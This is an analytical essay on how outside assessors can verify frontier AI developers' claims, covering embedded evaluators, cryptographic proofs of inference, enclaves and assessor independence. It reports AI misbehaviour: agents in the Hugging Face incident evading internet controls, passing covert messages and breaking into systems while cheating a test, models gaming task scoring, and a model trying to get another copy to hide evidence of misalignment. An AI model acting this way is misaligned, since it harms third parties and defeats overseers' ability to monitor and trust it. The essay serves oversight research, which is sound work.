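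Reading a model's chain of thought catches only some of its evaluation awareness. Anthropic looked for signs of this awareness in the activations of Mythos Preview and found them at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that the model put into words. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with awareness, in Mythos Preview and in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so part of that increase could be a side effect. Still, an outsider with black-box access could not have done the experiment.

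Apollo Research concludes that assessors should assume a model is always aware that it is being tested and that this awareness affects the results of any black-box evaluation. It asks for access to the raw chain of thought and activations, the ability to fine-tune the model, and versions of the model with reduced safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same. More generally, it proposes that outside assessors get the same forms of access the developer's own testers relied on, or something equivalent, unless the developer can show that the assessors don't need it. This last proposal is the hardest for a developer to resist, because the developer's own use of a method is some evidence that it is practical and useful.

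Apollo has an interest in the answer, because the argument favours its own line of work and three of its staff were among Casper's co-authors. The argument's assumption may also be too broad. Detecting a test is unlikely to make a model hide an ability it otherwise displays readily, and GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when it seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The argument is much stronger for tests of deception or sabotage, because a deceptive model would also behave well under observation.

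### Dangers that arise before release

Most outside testing has examined the final version of a model shortly before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can harm people who never use it, even while it is still secret. Testing shortly before release is too late if thieves have already stolen the weights, employees have misused the model, or the model itself has pursued unintended goals during training or internal use.

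METR wanted developers to keep testing models before public release, which it considered probably necessary to prevent misuse by the public. It also wanted them to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. Britain's AI Security Institute has likewise suggested testing whenever a model in training surpasses the best earlier models, and again after release if the developer adds something significant, such as web search.

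Earlier tests would still test only the model, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around it. The same model might be fairly safe at a company that monitors all its AI agents and stops work after an alert, but dangerous at one that does neither. Apollo also makes the bolder claim that testing final versions could not have caught "recent incidents like the Hugging Face incident".

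### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. The models were largely looking for ways to cheat on the test.

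Apollo's claim is right about the model that caused most of the damage. OpenAI never meant to release it, so there would have been no final version for outsiders to test. The behaviour also began during training in May, when copies of the model that were supposed to work separately found ways to leave one another messages.

The claim needs some qualification for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. Sol played a smaller part, repeating one of the attacks and copying some private data to a public page. A thorough outside test of Sol, with reduced safeguards and tasks it could not solve honestly, might have shown that it would overstep its limits, but would hardly have predicted a break-in that grew out of weeks of communication among many agents on OpenAI's own systems.

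The more useful warnings were in the company's records. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed its tests, but the people leading the response did not know how the agents had been communicating. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in, OpenAI linked the attack to its own models.

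An assessor with access to those alerts and to the staff who handled them might have recognised the pattern. Apollo sees the incident as a case for embedded assessors, who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. But OpenAI's employees already had that access and missed the significance of what they saw. Outsiders assigned only to look for such behaviour might have done better. Still, the incident is stronger evidence that testing final versions is inadequate than that embedding assessors would be enough.

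Even afterwards, outsiders could examine only part of what had happened. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period included the attack on Hugging Face but not the first signs in May or the alert in June, so OpenAI did not ask the investigators to judge why it had failed to act on either.

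### Too few people and too little time

That investigation was also short. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. The original plan was for two days, as a reader pointed out on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI invited them back twice because of limitations in the data. Their 91-page report would presumably have been weaker if OpenAI had held them to the original plan.

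Testers who work before a release often have less time. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, July 2026) reports that some interviewees had recently been given days with a model, when they once had weeks. Several groups sometimes shared one connection and quickly reached its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to developers granting access voluntarily, saying "you have to stay on their good side." Money is also short. One test designer who wanted to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark from unpublished software flaws found that a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

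Rushing an assessment can badly distort its result. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about six hours. An assessor with no time for the review would have published a figure about twice as high. That error would have exaggerated the model's abilities, but a rushed assessor can also miss a danger.

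Assessors with deeper access still need time to read the documents and run the experiments. Casper and colleagues observe that the developer's own code and notes can save outsiders weeks of work, but only if the outsiders have enough people to use them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (November 2026) announced that six Apollo staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, studying models in training, testing and internal use. Yet Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs better than any outsider can, so even a team of this size will often need OpenAI's staff to explain what it finds.

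## Whether an assessor can check what the developer says

When a developer answers an assessor's question, the assessor learns only what the company is willing to vouch for. To verify the answer, the assessor needs evidence that would probably look different if the answer were false. Without it, the assessor relies on the company's honesty and competence, since a company can be wrong about its own models. METR had to rely on both when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 and two of Anthropic's Claude models in 2025.

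### What METR asked about GPT-5

METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5's reasoning model around its release in August 2025. It estimated that the model could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person two and a quarter hours, in line with the trend in earlier models. It also had another AI model check 789 test runs for sandbagging, and found no clear evidence of it. But a more dangerous model could have produced the same results if OpenAI had trained it to conceal an ability or to keep incriminating thoughts out of its chain of thought.

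METR therefore gave OpenAI a checklist about the assumptions behind its analysis. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) summarises some of the answers.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had not trained the model in a way that would make it hide relevant information or make METR's results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning |
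| The model was not much better than existing models at sandbagging or at sabotaging research | The capabilities METR measured fitted the growth in training compute, and there was no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results matched what OpenAI's researchers had seen | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and of no technique or internal tool that drastically improved performance |

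METR concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, sabotage research, strategically mislead researchers about its abilities, or replicate itself outside human control. According to OpenAI, the background information gave METR "much higher confidence" in these conclusions than it had in earlier evaluations of this kind. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) confirms that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

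Some increase in confidence was reasonable. A company that gives a specific false answer takes a bigger risk than one that keeps quiet, because any employee who knows better can contradict it. A direct question may also prompt somebody at the company to look for the answer. But half of the assertions in the table concern only what OpenAI knew or had reason to expect, and a company that had never investigated could have made them in good faith.

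### An answer that turned out to be wrong

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage, and agreed with its conclusion. METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions. One was that the model did not do especially large amounts of computation between visible tokens, since such computation might let it reason without writing anything down. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training, and that Anthropic had run monitoring that should have caught this. METR listed the assumptions but was unable to publish the answers, so readers mostly do not know which ones Anthropic confirmed.

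In one known case, Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down, and staff who monitor its reasoning would then see nothing wrong. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report, and METR cited the pressure in one of the three criticisms it classed as significant. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside Anthropic.

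METR's follow-up led Anthropic to look again and report an error it had not noticed, even though this weakened its own case. That is a good argument for asking questions, but METR relied on Anthropic to find and disclose the error. A company trying to deceive METR could have repeated its first answer. When METR published the review, it acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

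### Tests, records and people

An assessor's own tests can contradict a developer's statement about what a model can do, if the tests are precise enough. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with updated checklist answers from OpenAI and access to the raw chain of thought. The model cheated so often that METR's estimate of how long a task it could complete was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. As with Mythos 5, it relied instead on the long-term trend and on evidence from the developer, in this case other benchmark scores, and judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR was therefore using evidence from OpenAI that its own tests should have checked.

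An assessor also learns little from tests about how a developer trained or monitored a model. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which Sol had misbehaved during internal use, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found this fairly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught the behaviour and reported it. But METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade the monitoring. It wrote that an assessor cannot tell a well-behaved model from an evasive one without deep access to internal systems.

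Raw records are harder to slant than summaries. For the sabotage review, Anthropic gave METR unredacted sample data from its alignment tests and the internal evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. But a sample is a fair guide to the rest only if the assessor chooses it, and some records are themselves estimates. For example, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's figures for the increase in effective computing power from an earlier model to Opus 4. METR also advised Anthropic to put more effort into documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers.

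Interviews can show whether staff believe what their employer has written. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers and so could not just repeat them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

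A single interview is unlikely to expose a false answer. Suppose one in twenty of the relevant employees knows the answer is false and would admit it. Interviewing one relevant employee at random would expose the falsehood 5% of the time, while interviewing 20 would expose it about 64% of the time. Volunteers are not a random sample, and people with something to hide are unlikely to come forward. Even many interviews would miss a mistake that everyone at the company shares.

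Whistleblowers may include people an interviewer would not think to approach. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the checklist answers, so that anyone who spotted a false one could object. It also asked whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report or on documents behind it, such as the system card. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety framework related to sabotage. This did not fully answer the question, because an employee could complain that a system card was inaccurate without alleging a breach of the framework. The reply was also Anthropic's own account of complaints against it. The absence of complaints is weak evidence that a company's statements are accurate, especially about secrets that few people know, because a whistleblower has to know the truth, recognise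 that the company has misstated it, and be willing to risk a career.

The law could make lying riskier for developers. Anthropic has proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about its compliance with its own framework, partly so that existing whistleblower protections would apply. The proposal would not have covered an honest mistake like the one about the chain of thought. Penalties might also lead a company's lawyers to replace "no" with "not to our knowledge" in its answers to assessors.

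### Proving which model produced an answer

Cryptography can settle a few factual questions without relying on anyone's word, such as whether customers get the same model that an assessor tested. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer could swap versions between the test and the release, because the version that does best in an audit may not sell best.

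A developer can also change a model's behaviour without replacing the model. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed in the system card for Claude Fable that it would silently degrade the model's answers, possibly by altering the user's prompt, when a classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. After a public outcry, Anthropic switched to visibly passing such requests to another model. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could secretly make similar changes for a small group of users, or even one person, and that outsiders would find this very hard to detect. Forethought suggests that companies pledge not to do this, so that employees would have a clear breach to report if it happened.

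Cryptographers hope to provide stronger evidence. Their basic tool is a hash, a short string calculated from a file in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same string. A developer that publishes the hash of a model's weights has committed itself to those weights without revealing them. A check might then go as follows:

1. The developer publishes the hash of the weights.
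2. Each time the model answers a request, the developer records intermediate steps of the calculation and commits itself to that record in the same way.
3. The auditor then picks some steps at random.
4. The developer proves that those steps follow from the committed weights.

The auditor has to choose which steps to check after the developer has committed itself, or the developer could do only those steps honestly. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which combines a published hash with random audits, reports that its records take up about one kilobyte per token. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to models of up to 70 billion parameters.

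Sampling catches habitual cheating much better than rare cheating. If a developer falsifies one of the hundred steps that produce an answer, and the auditor checks ten at random, the auditor has a 10% chance of catching it. After 30 such answers, the chance of having caught at least one is about 96%. A developer that falsified a single important answer would probably go undetected.

A developer can let an assessor check every step of a calculation by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters, and propose a lighter method. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's account of a verification workshop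 it hosted with the Center for AI Safety, describes real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary computer check an answer from a commercial model without learning even how many layers the model has. Its proof would show that the provider has a valid record of the named model producing that answer, but not which chip ran the model.

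None of these proofs shows whether the model is safe. They also do not show that it is the same model that underwent an earlier safety test, unless the assessor recorded the hash of what it tested. *Seal, Then Sample* says that a commitment binds "particular weights, not a marketing name". A proof that covered only the weights would not detect an altered prompt like the ones Anthropic had planned for Fable. The developer can also refuse to complete a check after seeing which steps the auditor has chosen, although the auditor would know that it had refused.

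Anthropic has built a related system for its own security. *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) described a plan to develop "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs in a way that ties them to a specific set of weights. The company was worried that sophisticated attackers might secretly modify a model after training. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported a prototype that runs on the production systems that serve its models and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless glitch. Anthropic now calls the work "inference verification" because it thinks the old name suggested a narrower approach than it needs.

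This is the best evidence so far that a frontier developer can run such checks on working systems. But Anthropic designed the checks to protect itself from intruders, and does not mention outsiders checking the results in its update. A signature shows that whoever holds the signing key vouches for an output. If the developer holds the key, an assessor who distrusts the developer gains little from the signature.

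### Testing inside a sealed environment

A secure computing environment, or enclave, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates and encrypts, so that even the computer's operator should not be able to see inside. The developer and the assessor first agree on the code that will run there. The chip then issues a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the code it has loaded. Once both sides confirm that this is the code they approved, the developer sends in the model and the assessor sends in the questions, both encrypted.

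In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions, using software from the nonprofit OpenMined. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither assessor could see the weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the responses. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the results of its test. Anthropic and the British institute had tried the same software in 2024, but only with public material, including the old model GPT-2. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreed to work with OpenMined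 on such methods, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*.

If the enclave works as intended, both sides know that the approved code ran, and the developer cannot train later models on questions it never saw. Attestation does not by itself show that the developer loaded the same model it sells. *Attestable Audits*, a 2025 prototype, helps by including hashes of the model, test code and questions in the attestation, so that others can confirm which combination produced a score. The prototype used a model with its weights compressed to four bits each to fit the enclave, and this compression slightly lowered the model's scores.

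*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's enclave slows an 8-billion-parameter model by less than 7% and a 70-billion-parameter model by almost nothing. The largest frontier models are harder to run in enclaves because their weights take up several terabytes, and *AViD Workshop 2026* describes current systems as typically unsuitable for running them at scale.

Users of an enclave still have to trust the company that made the chip and anyone with physical access to it. The August test ran on Google's cloud, so the assessors relied partly on Google's physical security to keep their questions secret from Google. The developer may also control the keys. Anthropic explains that in its own design for confidential computing, the decision about which environments to trust ultimately rests with a keyserver, the computer that manages the decryption keys. The company is exploring arrangements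 in which other parties validate the code and run independent keyservers, which would make an outside assessment considerably more convincing.

### True statements that leave something out

Every check described so far starts with something the developer supplied, such as an answer, a record or a set of weights. A check can show that this material is accurate, but not that the developer has handed over everything relevant. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company. Auditors may find that a flagship product is well controlled while a riskier research model runs elsewhere, or the company may loosen a filter after they leave. Readers of risk reports face the same difficulty. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found Anthropic's August 2026 report moderately reassuring, but only on the presumption that the company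 was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

METR included a catch-all in its checklist to address omissions. It asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not withheld any other information that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous capabilities might be. In Milgrom's model of disclosure, the buyer has to be able to check such a statement, but METR could not. The catch-all makes a deliberate omission a false statement, which a whistleblower could expose, but somebody has to discover the omission first.

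An assessor can more easily check whether a developer has disclosed everything when hidden activity would use something countable, such as chips. Training a large model or running it widely takes a great many of them. An assessor who knew how many chips a company had could ask it to account for them all, and a large gap might point to an undeclared model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware partly for this reason. Sensors that measure a data centre's power consumption could support such a count. They give only a rough picture, but *AViD Workshop 2026* suggests that a hostile operator may find outside measurements harder to manipulate than reports from its own machines. Researchers are still working on how to prove how much computation went into a particular training run.

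Even a perfect count of chips would not reveal an alert that staff ignored, an incident that nobody wrote down or an unwelcome test result that the company left out of its report. Hiding these takes almost no computing power, and an assessor will usually learn of them only from the company's staff or internal systems.

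## Trusted access: confidential and embedded assessment

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let a few outsiders investigate first-hand. Their programmes are a form of trusted access, in which a developer gives selected assessors confidential access to models or information under agreed conditions. Some assessors work from their own offices with a set of documents and a connection to an unreleased model, while embedded assessors work inside the developer.

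Developers use similar names for programmes that give vetted customers access to a model the general public cannot use. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview was one such programme. The developer checks the customer, for example by confirming that a security firm is genuine, but the customer has no obligation to give anyone an opinion of the developer. The firm may learn a good deal about the model by using it, but this does not amount to a risk assessment.

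### What each side gives up

Under trusted access, a developer shares confidential information with a few people, who report their conclusions publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Sharing this information in confidence with a few people avoids most of the drawbacks of publishing it.

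The public gives up the chance to judge the evidence and instead has to judge whether the assessor saw the right material, understood it and was free to report it. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests go wrong, and independence, which rules out holding equity in the company. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, also calls for repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If others can repeat a test, they can check at least one part of the assessor's work without special access.

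METR worked under similar terms before it had an ongoing team inside a company. When it assessed four developers in early 2026, it wrote a private report for each of them. Each company then approved what non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. Some arrangements have given assessors much less access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report it reviewed. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but asked for no redactions. In both cases the developer assembled most of the evidence about its own conduct, whereas an embedded assessor can look for evidence directly.

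### METR inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge in full. The evaluators were to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work.

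The team has six members. According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic gives them company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. It encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures.

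"Employee-like" therefore means like an employee who assesses risk. Such an employee could not normally open everything that an executive or a training engineer can, so METR presumably can't either. But the list of redactions suggests that METR may see some very sensitive material, since Anthropic would hardly need the right to remove information METR could never see.

The access proved useful to METR, which published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, three weeks after the announcement. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. For a related review, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August risk report and a large amount of other non-public data. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic and colleagues had only the risk report to work from.

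Anthropic made this commitment unilaterally and can make METR leave at any time. Gyges objects that the company can revoke any authority METR has over it.

### Other assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic announced employee-like access only for METR.

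OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access there too. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The last two study what happens inside models or how they behave. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes much of what OpenAI has agreed with the four, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details Transluce's own terms.

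| Arrangement | What the assessor examines | Duration and ending |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Ongoing since October 2026, while Anthropic consents |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | The first phase covers that one run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
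| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with two public reports |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December 2026; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Goodfire publishes findings as the work progresses |

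Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and the model might learn to cheat in the process. Under its terms with OpenAI, METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, but it needs a new agreement to follow a lead into a different run. Goodfire's work is further from outside assessment, since it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair, though better tools for studying models may still make the models safer.

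Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will be able to use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They will also see selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will be able to see some of the gaps in the evidence.

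If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This could be important because Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident, so under these terms the public would not have learned of a similar problem from Transluce's report.

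Conversations with staff are the most contested part of OpenAI's programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who wanted to report a problem quietly would therefore expect the company to find out, and might well say nothing.

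Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule has some justification, since an employee may be mistaken or repeat a rumour. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it still can't disclose what the employee said.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. One of the four assessors says much the same about its own access, which makes his conclusion hard to dispute. The programme may still produce valuable findings, since almost no outsider could have obtained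 the records of a large training run a year earlier.

### How far assessors resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station resident examiners at the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work quite well, because a resident examiner sits among the bank's staff, sees records before anyone has summarised them, and can pursue a question for months. Banks also hold information they could not publish without harming their customers, so the public depends on someone seeing it in confidence.

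The two jobs differ most in authority. In the United States, examiners of national banks are government employees. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. A bank cannot choose its examiners, limit them to one department or make them leave. If they find something seriously wrong, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. METR can ask questions and publish its conclusions, but Anthropic could lawfully ignore both.

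Bank examiners can also compare what they find with a large body of settled rules about capital, lending and record-keeping. Frontier AI has few such rules, so an embedded assessor has to work out what a well-run AI company would look like while judging whether the developer is one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, therefore wants outside investigators to behave less like auditors and more like scientists, who form hypotheses about the risk and look for evidence on them.

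Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check because its position is revocable, its staff is small and it has ties to Anthropic, and suspects that the proposal is meant to evade oversight. If a check means someone who can stop the company, Gyges is right. But an assessor without that power can still find things out and report them. And a company that wanted only to avoid scrutiny would have had little reason to give up its veto over publication. The comparison with banks is misleading, however, if legislators take it to mean that frontier AI is already supervised.

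METR has one advantage over bank examiners because it can publish its conclusions while there is still time to act on them. Examiners' reports are confidential, so the public rarely learns what they found until a bank has failed. Legal powers also don't help if nobody uses them firmly. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found in its own review that its supervisors had identified some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

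### The security objection

Giving more people access to a developer's secrets increases the risk that those secrets will be leaked or stolen. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine this problem in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts from developers, assessors, governments and elsewhere, and Google supported the project. They describe how developers restrict access because they worry about security, which leaves assessors without the information they need.

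Hurel and colleagues name seven threats: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. Any of these might lead to someone using the model as a weapon. Deeper access generally carries more risk, and different kinds of access make different kinds of damage possible.

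| What the assessor can do | What could go wrong | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send many requests and read the answers | Somebody uses the answers to train an imitation, or leaks a working jailbreak | Limits on use, logs, and an agreed way to report jailbreaks |
| Fine-tune the model or remove its safeguards | A dangerous version escapes or somebody tampers with the original | Isolated copies that the developer deletes afterwards |
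| Read the weights | Somebody copies the whole model | Work on the developer's machines, with no means of exporting files |
| Read internal documents and talk to staff | The assessor reveals a trade secret or a security weakness by accident | Training, secure devices, and a check for sensitive details before publication |
| Log in with an account or key | A thief steals it, or it still works after the job is over | Strong authentication and automatic expiry |

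Hurel and colleagues propose measures that follow familiar security principles. For example, each person should get only the access their task requires, for a limited time, and everyone should plan for an attacker to eventually get in somewhere. Some measures are technical, others are procedures or contract terms, and each is the responsibility of the developer, the assessor or both.

The principle of minimum access conflicts with the reason for embedding assessors, because an assessor who must justify each document in advance will mostly find problems they already suspect. The early signs of the Hugging Face incident were scattered across alerts, an outage and the knowledge of several teams, and nobody would have known to request them together. A developer can reduce this conflict by letting assessors read widely on machines that cannot export anything and recording what they open, instead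 of approving each file beforehand. It can also keep the model weights, the most dangerous asset, out of reach, since assessors do not need to copy them to read incident reports and interview staff.

The security worry has some basis. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, it saw attackers systematically probing its systems, including a failed attempt to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. It considered both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

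Outside testing can also put uninvolved people at risk. OpenAI describes third-party cybersecurity tests in which its models were supposed to attack a simulated target without internet access. A configuration error let the models reach the internet, and the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site, apparently through a basic weakness. According to an investigation by the security firm Irregular, it also found and used login credentials there.

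These cases are a good argument against letting assessors keep a developer's secrets on their own systems, but a weaker argument against embedding. Embedded assessors use the developer's equipment in the developer's offices, so a thief who broke into METR's servers would find less worth stealing. The greater danger is that an assessor is careless or disloyal, and six more people add little to that danger in a company with a large staff. Keeping outsiders away also does not keep a model secure, since the Hugging Face attack began on OpenAI's own systems.

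Developers can manage the risk from individual assessors by vetting them. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Vetting is reasonable, but it would also let a developer reject a persistent critic and call it a security decision. If the assessor could publish how many people the developer had rejected, readers would at least notice a pattern.

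### Assessors who come to think like insiders

Assessors who share an office with the staff they are judging may start to share their assumptions. They hear the company's reasons every day and rarely hear its critics, and they may find it awkward to accuse people they know. In 2009, a review that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned from David Beim, a Columbia professor, found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised, even though they had legal authority.

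The invented example of 1,000 models shows how strong this effect would have to be to cancel the benefit of better access. Suppose an outside assessor sees the evidence for 40% of the adverse findings it ought to make, while an embedded assessor sees the evidence for 90%. The chance that a model is dangerous is then 14% after a clean report from the outside assessor and 4.7% after one from the embedded assessor. If the embedded assessor becomes so sympathetic that it explains away a third of its adverse findings, the chance of danger after its clean report rises to about 11%. The outside assessor would do better only if the embedded one explained away more than 55% of its adverse findings.

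Readers can't see how much sympathy an embedded assessor has for the company, even when it is a lot. They will tend to trust a report more because its author worked inside the company, so a captured assessor could do more harm than an uninformed one.

METR's early record at Anthropic is somewhat reassuring. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An assessor that simply adopted the company's view would not have published the second point. Still, METR had only just begun working inside Anthropic, and habits of deference may take years to form.

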